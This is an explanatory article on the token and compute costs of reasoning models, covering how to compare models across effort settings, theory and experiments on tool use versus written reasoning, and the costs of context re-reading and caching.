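# The token cost of long reasoning and how to compare AI models that spend unequal compute

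## What a reasoning token is and what an answer costs

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of a word. Since late 2024, most leading models have written out their reasoning before they answer, and developers call them reasoning models. This reasoning usually raises scores on hard questions, but it also takes computation, and the amount differs widely between models and between settings of the same model. Most rankings list scores without the computation used, so two models can appear equal even though one wrote several times as much text.

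A tie of this kind appeared in September 2026, when the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both of which newer versions have since replaced. At maximum effort, both scored 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. Astra generated about 27,000 tokens per task at a cost of $3.26, and Fable 5.1 about 78,000 at $7.63. Astra is the better deal for a buyer, but it is harder to tell which model is more capable, because the tie doesn't show what Astra would score with 78,000 tokens or Fable 5.1 with 27,000. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a far wider gap in tokens, 26-fold, between two models whose accuracy was within a percentage point.

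### One question, two runs

Suppose someone asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are not divisible by 3, 5 or 7. The token counts below are invented, but the steps are real.

In a plain run, the model answers by generating text only. It reads the question, say 40 tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again on the longer text. The model first writes a reasoning trace, in which it works on the problem. It counts the multiples of 3, 5 and 7 (333, 200 and 142), subtracts the overlaps (66, 47 and 28), adds back the nine multiples of 105, and subtracts the resulting 543 from 1,000. It may then recheck the sum. Suppose the trace takes 600 tokens and the final answer, 457, is given in another 20.

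The user may see only those last 20. In its developer guide, OpenAI explains that its models' reasoning tokens are hidden but still take up room in the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, and are billed as output. Their number ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. A sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists 348 output tokens, of which 312, or about nine tenths, are reasoning that the user sees only in summary or not at all.

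Two controls limit the length. An output cap is a hard limit on the tokens in one model call. An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, guides how much the model reasons without fixing a number; Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the run ends there. With a cap of 300 tokens, the run above might stop partway through the overlaps, and a grader would mark the question as failed even though the working was sound. The user may get no visible answer and still pay for the reasoning. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together.

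If the same model has a Python interpreter, the software around the model, called the harness, adds a description of the tool to the question. If that description is 300 tokens long, the model reads 340. It reasons for 80 tokens, then writes a 50-token tool call containing a one-line program that tests every number from 1 to 1,000. Generation stops while the harness runs the program, appends the 10-token result and calls the model again. The model reads everything so far, now 480 tokens, and writes its 20-token answer. The thousand divisibility tests used no tokens because they ran outside the model.

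Harder tasks repeat this loop many times. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows up to 500 turns per task in one of its tests of office work. Anthropic notes that each request in a tool loop has its own output cap, so the cap does not limit the run as a whole. The user also pays again, at the input price, for any reasoning from earlier turns that remains in the context. According to Anthropic, the model makes fewer and shorter tool calls at lower effort levels, so the effort setting can change what a model looks up or checks as well as how long it thinks.

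### Four ways to state the spending

Every token requires a pass through the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the approximation that most people still use, which is that a pass takes about 2 × N arithmetic operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens into vectors. The factor of 2 reflects the one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, those that a given token passes through.

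*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Flash, the smaller model in the series, has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. One token therefore takes about 26 billion operations, and a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens takes about 260 trillion. Counting all 284 billion parameters would overstate the work by a factor of about 22. The larger V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and takes about 98 billion operations per token, so it does the same amount of arithmetic in about 2,650 tokens.

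The rule leaves out mainly attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues counted this in a second term, 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the size of the vector that represents a token. In their standard design N is 12 × layers × width², so the attention term divided by 2 × N is context length / (12 × width). They could drop the attention term because they studied contexts of about a thousand tokens. For a model 8,192 wide, the two terms are equal at about 98,000 tokens, a length that long reasoning traces and tool runs do reach.

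Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* that the rule also treats all architectures alike, and they replace it with an estimate built up component by component. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million tokens in the context, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needs, because its form of attention takes less compute. V4-Pro has more active parameters, so 2 × N would have put it above V3.2. The approximation is serviceable at short context lengths but can put two models in the wrong order at very long ones.

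Four common measures of what an answer costs are operations, output tokens, total tokens and dollars. Output tokens are all the tokens the model generates in its reasoning, tool calls and final answer. Total tokens also include every token the model reads, counted each time the model reads it. The dollar cost depends on token prices, which are usually higher for writing than for reading. The table gives all four measures for the two runs above, assuming an imaginary model with 13 billion active parameters. It uses the prices that Artificial Analysis gave for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written.

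| | Plain run | Tool-using run |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 620 | 150 |
| Total tokens | 660 | 970 |
| Arithmetic operations (2 × N) | 17 trillion | 25 trillion |
| Price | 3.1 cents | 1.6 cents |

The tool-using run uses fewer output tokens and costs less, but has higher figures in the other two rows. If the provider stores its intermediate results between the two calls, however, the model has to process only about 500 tokens, and the operations fall to 13 trillion, fewer than in the plain run.

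Evaluators have not agreed on one measure of efficiency. Du and colleagues count output tokens, Prucs and colleagues estimate the number of operations, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports output tokens, cost and time, each averaged per task. A claim that one model is "more efficient" means little unless the reader knows which measure it refers to.

### The tests and how to read their scores

Six benchmarks come up again and again in this literature:

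- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; most evaluators use the 198 questions of its Diamond subset.
- Humanity's Last Exam: expert-level questions with short answers from across the academic disciplines.
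- FrontierMath: original mathematics problems, up to research level, with answers that a program can check.
- SWE-Bench Pro: bug fixes and feature requests in real software projects, which the model must carry out in the code so that the project's tests pass.
- Terminal-Bench: tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, again with automatic tests at the end.

Some of these benchmarks no longer separate the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The benchmarks matter here because many of the experiments on token use relied on them.

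The usual score is pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt, often averaged over several repeats to reduce noise. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, this is 83%. One has to apply the formula to each question before averaging, because p varies between questions. For example, a model that always solves one half of a test and never solves the other half has a pass@k of 50% however large k is.

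A pass@k score takes k times the tokens of a single attempt, and making use of it requires someone who can tell which attempt is right. It can also overstate a model's ability. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, five times on GPQA. Its average was 48.1%, but at least one of the five answers was correct on 74.2% of the questions, close to the 77.7% that the best reasoning model in the study averaged on single attempts. This is weak evidence that repeated attempts let GPT-4o catch up, because GPQA questions have four options, and five independent random guesses include the right one 76% of the time. The same gain would be much stronger evidence on a test with open answers, such as AIME.

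Since a score depends on spending, a single number per model is a single point on a curve. The accuracy-token curve plots the score against the tokens the model was allowed or used. Here are three invented models, each at three effort settings, with accuracy and average output tokens:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% at 2,000 | 70% at 6,000 | 74% at 20,000 |
| B | 50% at 3,000 | 68% at 10,000 | 80% at 60,000 |
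| C | 55% at 4,000 | 66% at 12,000 | 74% at 50,000 |

A ranking by best score puts B first, with A and C tied for second, but C used two and a half times as many tokens as A. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, A leads with 70% to B's 68%. B leads only at 60,000 tokens, and nobody has tested A at that budget, so the table isn't enough to tell whether B is the stronger model or just ran longest.

A setting is on the Pareto frontier if no other setting does at least as well on both accuracy and resource use and better on one of them. Here the frontier consists of all three settings of A and the high setting of B. In the September comparison, Artificial Analysis found every effort level of GPT-6 Astra, from low to max, on the frontier of index score against output tokens. The frontier excludes settings that nobody has a reason to choose, at least on that test and by that measure of resource use,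 but the choice among the rest is up to the buyer.

### From one model to many settings

Inference compute, the computation spent running a trained model, used to matter little when comparing scores. Models could already reason step by step when asked, but developers improved them mainly by training larger ones on more data. That changed in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which the research group Epoch AI calls the first reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train o1 to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch estimated that o1's predecessor, GPT-4o, would have needed about nine times as much initial training compute to match o1 on GPQA.

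Part of such a gain comes from better training and part from generating more tokens. The two can be roughly separated in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, because it can run with or without extended reasoning. Turning reasoning on multiplied its output tokens 10 to 20 times. Epoch AI estimated that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, but called all these estimates highly uncertain. Early reasoning models already differed widely in how many tokens they used to reach similar scores. On the 2025 AIME, Balachandran and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored within three percentage points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

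Developers have since made the amount of reasoning adjustable. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) lists three reasoning modes for V4, from no reasoning to the maximum. Current Claude models offer up to five effort levels. OpenAI has a similar scale and, separately, a "pro" mode that does more work per answer at any effort level. The same label can mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. According to Anthropic, the same level produces different amounts of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and the default level is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 but high on Opus 5.

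*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) argues that a buyer gets a model with a particular effort setting, output cap, prompt and price list, all as of a given date. Moon gave the 30 problems of AIME 2026 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without specifying an effort. Terra solved 28 at an average of 2.3 cents per call, and Fable 5 solved all 30 at an average of 21.6 cents. Thirty problems are too few to read much into a difference of two. The ninefold difference in price is less likely to be due to chance, but it isn't a clean comparison of the models, because Terra ran at medium effort by default and Fable 5 at high.

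## Theory: why writing out a computation costs more tokens than running it

In the divisibility example, the program tested a thousand numbers, and the model wrote no tokens for the tests themselves. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried to prove this advantage formally. They compared a model that can only write text with the same model connected to a program interpreter, and argued that under any token limit, some ways of solving problems are possible only with the interpreter.

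A program that loops over N cases stays about the same length as N grows, whereas text that works through the cases one at a time grows in proportion to N. If a question requires checking every integer from 1 to 10,000, and the model needs 10 tokens to write out each check, the written version takes 100,000 tokens. A program for the same checks takes about 40. Raising the limit to ten million adds only three zeros to the program, but the written version then takes 100 million tokens. Lin and Xu make the same comparison for other tasks, such as solving n linear equations. The text of a solution by hand grows at least with n², and with n³ if the model writes out every operation, while a call to a numerical library fits on one line.

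The program saves this much only if the data and the results stay outside the conversation. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients. If the question includes them, both models have to read them, and the one with the interpreter may also have to copy them into its program. If a program prints all 10,000 results, the model has to read those too. Counting is ideal because a short description specifies every case and the answer is one number.

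### The two theorems

Lin and Xu's first theorem is about which trajectories a model can produce. A trajectory is one complete sequence of reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answer. A model's support is the set of all trajectories with a probability above zero. Almost any text has some tiny probability, so Lin and Xu use the empirical support, which includes only trajectories with a probability of at least ε, a chosen threshold. According to the theorem, for some threshold and some family of problems, the tool-using model's empirical support contains every trajectory in the text-only model's, as well as additional trajectories.

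The first part of the proof shows that the tool-using model loses nothing, because it can ignore its tool and write whatever the text-only model would write. The second part uses a problem whose solution requires the output of a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of d binary digits for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. The tool-using model queries the oracle and always gets the right string, while the text-only model has to guess and is right with probability 2^(−d). If d is 20 and the tool-using model produces a certain correct trajectory half the time, the text-only model produces it about once in two million attempts. Any threshold between those two probabilities puts the trajectory in the tool-using model's support but not in the text-only model's.

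The first part has a small gap, because it works for the plain support but the theorem is about the empirical support. A model that calls its tool half the time may write each text-only solution only half as often as before, and some of those solutions could then drop below the threshold. The second part is sound, but it has little to do with tokens, because no amount of reasoning reveals the oracle's string. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealization of hash functions such as SHA-256, which scramble an input into a fixed-length string. But SHA-256 is a public algorithm, and a text-only model could in principle work through it step by step in a very long text. The proof fits a search engine better, because a search engine returns facts that the model cannot derive. Lin and Xu extend the proof to search in an appendix.

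The second theorem matters more for calculations. It introduces a token budget B. A trajectory's token count includes the prompt, the model's own text and all tool inputs and outputs. Two trajectories are equivalent if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm, so each class of equivalent trajectories represents one strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under budget B if at least one trajectory in its class has nonzero probability and uses at most B tokens. The theorem states that for any non-trivial class of algorithmic problems, the text-only model's feasible support is a strict subset of the tool-using model's.

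Again, the tool-using model can do everything the text-only model does by ignoring its tool. It can also run algorithms that the text-only model can't write out within the token budget B. When the written-out version of an algorithm grows with the size of the problem, a large enough problem pushes the text past B, while the program hardly grows and stays within the budget. For example, checking 10,000 integers at 10 tokens each takes 100,000 tokens, which exceeds a budget of 50,000.

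### Where the budget theorem falls short

The theorem as printed has its terms in the wrong order, so it states that at a single problem size, n_B, the tool-using model has the advantage under every budget. No such size exists, because a large enough budget always lets the text-only model finish. At 10,000 integers, a little over 100,000 tokens is enough, and a larger range only raises the budget needed. The proof fixes the budget first and then picks the size, so it supports the weaker claim that for every budget, the tool-using model has the advantage on a large enough problem. The subscript in n_B suggests that Lin and Xu meant this. The weaker claim leaves open whether the problems in a given benchmark are large enough. With a budget of a million tokens, for example, a text-only model could check nearly 100,000 integers in writing.

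The requirement that a trajectory have nonzero probability is also very lenient. A strategy counts as feasible even if the model finds it once in a billion attempts, so feasible support is a poor predictor of a model's score. The theorem does not apply to questions that need no long computation. If a chemistry question only requires recalling one reaction, there is no loop for a program to replace, and the tool's description only makes the prompt longer.

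A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. In the divisibility example, the plain run counted multiples and corrected for overlaps instead of testing each of the thousand numbers, and it would need hardly more tokens for a range of 10,000 or ten million. In Lin and Xu's terms this is a different strategy, so it doesn't contradict their theorem. But grading depends only on the answer, so to show that a question takes many tokens for a text-only model, one would have to show that every way of solving it in text is long.

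### How short can the text be?

Models write out reasoning because they can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers, and a long series of steps that depend on one another may not fit into one pass through them. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result on the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that, in theory, the gain depends on how the number of reasoning steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only logarithmically, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any procedure that needs a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial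 time. The content of the steps matters as well as their number. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers solved a family of step-by-step problems perfectly with their reasoning and fell to chance when the researchers erased it.

The written reasoning can still be shorter than the computation. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether all the digits in a string of 0s and 1s are 1s. A machine that works step by step has to inspect every digit, but a transformer can search the whole string for a 0 in a single operation, without writing any reasoning. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that a transformer can reproduce T steps of any machine with a fixed, finite memory using a number of layers that grows only with the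 logarithm of T. Transformers found such shortcuts in ordinary training, but the shortcuts tended to fail on inputs longer than those in training.

For some problems, however, researchers have proved that the text must be long. Amiri and colleagues studied a simplified transformer in which each attention unit looks at exactly one position. They showed that to solve parity, which means determining whether the number of 1s in a string is even or odd, it needs reasoning at least proportional in length to the string. The same holds for multiplying numbers and finding a median. They also trained transformers on parity with only every second, third or later running total written out. The models still worked with about two of every three steps left out, but not many more, so the reasoning could be shortened only by a constant factor.

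Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) reached similar results in *Reasoning About Reasoning* with a different simplification. They assumed that wherever the input is cut in two, only a fixed amount of information about the first part can reach the token being written. They proved that three tasks then need a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the length of the input: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, finding two numbers in a list whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The proof constructs two inputs with different answers. If the reasoning is too short, the model receives identical information about both inputs at every step, so it writes the same reasoning and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Not every task needs more tokens when the input is longer.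 Following a chain of k references through a list takes only k tokens, however long the list is.

Tomlinson and colleagues then tested real models. On all three tasks, the number of reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, now an older model, grew roughly linearly as inputs increased from 5 to 101 items. On easier tasks, the number often levelled off. The researchers also switched off the built-in reasoning and asked the model to reason in a set number of words. With 50 or 100 words, accuracy fell as the inputs grew. But with 200 words, the model was near-perfect on two of the tasks even at 101 items, which suggests that its usual reasoning was longer than necessary.

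These proofs don't fill the gap in Lin and Xu's argument, because they relate the length of the text to the length of the input. In the loop example the input is tiny, and only the computation is long. A more general argument is that a model that solved such a problem with little text would itself be a fast algorithm for it, so a problem with no fast algorithm can't be solved with little text. But as Tomlinson and colleagues point out, mathematicians have hardly any proofs that a specific problem has no fast algorithm. For most benchmark questions, then, nobody can prove how many tokens a plain run needs, and researchers can only observe how many it uses.

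That number also depends on how the model organizes its notes. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a method for answering questions that break down into n smaller ones by writing one token per sub-question. An earlier method took n + (n − 1) + (n − 2) and so on, down to 1. For 1,000 sub-questions, the newer method writes 1,000 tokens and the earlier one about 500,000, and neither uses a tool.

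### Reading the same conversation again

Lin and Xu's measure of token cost counts each token once, which suits their purpose of checking whether a trajectory fits into the context window. But it leaves out the repeated reading that tools cause, since the model reads the whole conversation again after every tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reports that a single request to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can lead to hundreds of such calls.

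Suppose the prompt has p tokens, every turn adds m new tokens, and the run takes k turns. On the first turn the model reads p tokens, on the second p + m, on the third p + 2m, and on the last p + (k − 1)m. Adding these up gives

kp + mk(k − 1)/2

tokens read. With p = 2,000, m = 1,000 and k = 20, the first term is 40,000 and the second 190,000, which makes 230,000 tokens read. If the tool results are short enough to ignore, the model has written 20,000. A plain run that also writes 20,000 tokens reads only the 2,000 of the prompt. The two runs have equal output tokens, but their total tokens are 250,000 and 22,000, an 11-fold gap.

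The gap depends on how many turns the model splits its work into. In the table, the prompt is always 2,000 tokens and the output 20,000, and only the number of turns changes.

| Turns | Written per turn | Tokens read | Total tokens | Multiple of the plain run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain run) | 20,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 230,000 | 250,000 | 11.4 |
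| 100 | 200 | 1,190,000 | 1,210,000 | 55 |

Long tool results widen the gap further. If each of the 20 turns also added 1,000 tokens of search results or program output, the model would read 420,000 tokens, and the total would be 20 times that of the plain run. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) notes that the tokens read also make up most of the total for single agents that receive the full history at every turn.

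A harness can limit the growth by shortening the conversation, but the model may then lose details it needs later. Codex, for example, replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives essentially the same sum for resent history and compares it with a context held to a fixed size, for which the tokens read grow only in proportion to the number of turns. If the harness in the 20-turn example never let the conversation exceed 6,000 tokens, the model would read at most 120,000 in total.

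### What caching changes

Providers can avoid most of the repeated work by caching, or storing intermediate results between calls. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the work of running the model becomes "linear rather than quadratic" in the length of the conversation. In the best case, the model in the 20-turn example processes each token once, 22,000 in all, as in the plain run. The total-token count is still 250,000 because it includes text that the model reads from the cache.

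The bill falls somewhere in between. *EfficientSkill* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the provider charges a reduced rate for text that was already in the previous call and the full input rate for anything new. In the example, 209,000 of the 230,000 tokens read are charged at the reduced rate and 21,000 at the full rate. If prices are again $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and cached text is discounted by 90% (the rate in one of the paper's calculations), the tool-using run costs $1.42, compared with $3.30 without caching and $1.02 for the plain run. The tool-using run therefore uses 11 times as many total tokens as the plain run but costs about 40% more.

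*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that even with caching, every new token still has to attend to all the cached ones. With C cached and U new tokens, this work grows roughly as U × (C + U). In the example, it comes to 3 million units on the second turn and 21 million on the twentieth, although both turns add 1,000 tokens. The work grows the same way in a plain run, since each token it writes also attends to everything before it.

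Caching also fails easily, because a cache hit requires the new prompt to begin with exactly the same text as the old one. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. Chang and colleagues measured hit rates of up to 99% in the coding agent Claude Code, whose harness only adds to the end of the conversation. The rate was 1% or lower in DeepResearch, a search agent that rearranges its context from turn to turn. The provider may also delete the stored results while a slow tool is running. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a cost measure that counts the whole context again at every turn, as if the cache were always lost. This is a reasonable worst case, but it would greatly overstate the computation in a run like Claude Code's.

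### How much writing a tool has to save

Tools break even when the writing they save offsets the extra reading they require. In the 20-turn example, the model reads 228,000 more tokens than in the plain run. To break even on total tokens, the tools would have to save that much writing, or about 22,800 checks at 10 tokens each. In dollars, the break-even point without caching is about 46,000 tokens of writing, because written tokens cost five times as much as read ones. With caching, it is about 8,000 tokens, or 800 checks. A model that settles the question with one short program needs only two turns, so it breaks even quickly by any of these measures.

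Theory thus predicts that tools save tokens on long enumerations for which the model knows no shortcut, and that they can add tokens on other questions, especially over many turns. It doesn't predict what a given model will do. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, describe an ideal run in which the model specifies the computation once and executes it outside. But Su and colleagues found that models often work out a problem in text first and then call a tool to confirm the result, so they use tokens on both. In tests of agents that work with images as well as text, *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found no reliable reduction in generated tokens from switching the tools on. Only experiments can also show how many benchmark questions contain a long enumeration.

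## Experiments that give the same model tools or take them away

The most direct way to find out what tools do is to run one model on the same questions with and without them. The model's training is the same in both conditions, so a difference in score or tokens must come from the run, though not necessarily from the tool's results. A run with tools also has a longer prompt, more turns, a harness that decides when to stop, and often different limits, and each of these can change the answer. For example, a model with a calculator may do better because the arithmetic is right, or because a second turn lets it correct a mistake.

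### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about tool access began with a study that used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and allowed no tools. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the player has to move the top N − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1 moves for N discs.

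In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to write out every move. They solved the small versions but failed on larger ones, and their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi was near zero by about ten discs. Putting the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning has a basic limit that more thinking does not overcome.

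*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that named Claude Opus as a co-author, attributed the failures to the output cap. A complete list of moves for a large puzzle is too long to fit within the cap. The table shows the length of these lists, assuming 10 tokens per move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
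| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The Apple researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens. At 15 discs, the list of moves is five times longer than that limit allows, so a score of zero is not evidence about reasoning. At ten discs, a model could write the whole list twice, once in its reasoning and once in its answer, and use only a third of the limit. The first version of the reply said the largest puzzle that would fit had seven or eight discs, but only by assuming that the tokens grow with the square of the number of moves, which nothing in the puzzle requires. Lawsen later wrote that the reply had started as a joke and contained errors.

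The reply's objection about River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, was stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three, but the Apple researchers had marked the models as failing when they didn't find one.

Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, rather than list the moves themselves, and several did so in under 5,000 tokens. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), Song, Yue and Zhang gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for the Apple puzzles. With these tools, the reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to contain every move. The models still failed once there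 were around eight discs. When the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

So part of the original claim survived, because the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text, even when the text fitted into the budget. Occasional errors on single moves could explain this without a deep limit on reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves eight discs in 77% of attempts, ten discs in 36%, and 15 discs almost never. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues reduced this kind of error by having a model write one move per call and choosing each move by a vote among repeated calls. Their system solved 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

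In the retests with code, a model that writes the program for the Tower of Hanoi may only be recalling it, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

### A puzzle with no textbook solution

Koplow and colleagues avoided this problem with randomly generated formulas, which a model is very unlikely to have seen. Each formula is a list of terms. A term combines one switch variable with three of twelve other variables and equals 1 only if all four are 1. The formula's output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the first g terms and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and must name the three variables in the next term. There are 220 choices, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

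To solve the task, the model first works out which known terms equal 1 in each example and cancels their effect on the output. The remainder shows whether the new term equals 1 in that example. The three variables must equal 1 in every example where the new term does. The first step takes up to 32 × g checks, where g is the number of known terms. That is 480 checks with 15 known terms and 8,160 with 255. A program does them all in one short loop.

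Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both at high effort, with and without the provider's code tool.

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

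Four more Sol runs with code at 255 terms ended in server errors, but even if they count as failures, Sol's score there is 88%. Ten runs per condition at 15 terms are too few to show where the decline begins, but the gap at 127 and 255 terms is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller models failed with fewer terms. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, fell to about chance level with 31 known terms when it reasoned in text, but was nearly perfect with code.

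The researchers measured tokens for the small models at 31 terms, counting both what the models read and what they wrote. The largest increase with tools was about 35%, for 4-billion-parameter models that needed several calls. The 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with tools than without, because their shorter reasoning more than offset the repeated reading. These averages are per attempt, so they understate the advantage of code. A model that answers at chance level needs about 220 attempts per correct answer, so a model that succeeds most of the time with code uses far fewer tokens per correct answer, even if each attempt takes 35% more.

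Koplow and colleagues also tested which part of the tool loop was responsible. After a small model had solved a step with code, they switched off execution and asked for the next term, leaving the whole conversation in place, including the working program and its output. The model could revise its answer up to three times, but its accuracy never exceeded 0.4%. Extra turns and a working program in the conversation did not help without code execution.

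### Competition mathematics

Few benchmark questions contain such a pure loop. After proving their theorems, Lin and Xu ran an experiment on AIME and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They compared Qwen3-8B without tools to a version they had trained to use Python, and let both write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

| Test | Attempts | Text only | With Python |
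|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On Omni-MATH, the text-only model needed eight attempts to reach the score that the tool-using model reached in one. With 256 attempts each, 15.4% of all the problems were solved only by the tool-using model, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. Lin and Xu also had another model rate how well each problem lends itself to computation. The tool-using model's advantage was largest on the most computational problems, but even on the least computational ones it was about nine percentage points at 256 attempts.

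The two models in this comparison differ in their weights as well as their access to the tool. Lin and Xu trained the tool-using model with reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, while the text-only model in the table is plain Qwen3-8B, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the tool. The output limit may also have cut off more of the text-only runs, which have to write out their calculations. The results are scores at the same output limit, so they don't show which model used fewer tokens.

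On AIME 2025, the model with a code interpreter wrote about 4,000 tokens on average before its first call and made 1.3 rounds of calls per problem. Lin and Xu then changed the training to favour early calls. The model now made its first call after about 1,000 tokens and made 3.3 rounds of calls, but its accuracy stayed the same. When and how often a model calls its tools therefore depends partly on its training, and two models with the same interpreter can use quite different numbers of tokens to reach the same score.

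### Tools that return nothing

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) separated the effect of a tool's results from that of the rest of the loop by keeping the loop and removing the results. They tested six open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters under three conditions. In the first, the models reasoned without tools. In the second, they could call working tools up to six times. In the third, they had the same tool descriptions and loop, but every tool replied "no information". The accuracies below are averages over the six models.

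| Questions about | Reasoning, no tools | Working tools | Empty tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 53% | 92% | 44% |
| Networks | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| Musical scores | 43% | 55% | 42% |
| Financial tables | 70% | 53% | 45% |
| Mathematics | 77% | 68% | 65% |

The difference between the first and third columns is how much the loop itself lowers the score, and the difference between the third and second is how much the tools' information raises it. For molecules, where the tool answers the question outright, for example by counting the atoms, the loop lowers the score by 9 points and the information raises it by 48. For mathematics, the loop lowers the score by about 12 points, and the information, from a calculator and an equation solver, raises it by only about 3. A plain comparison of tools on and tools off would combine these two effects into a loss of 9 or 10 points, which might wrongly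 suggest that calculators make models worse at mathematics.

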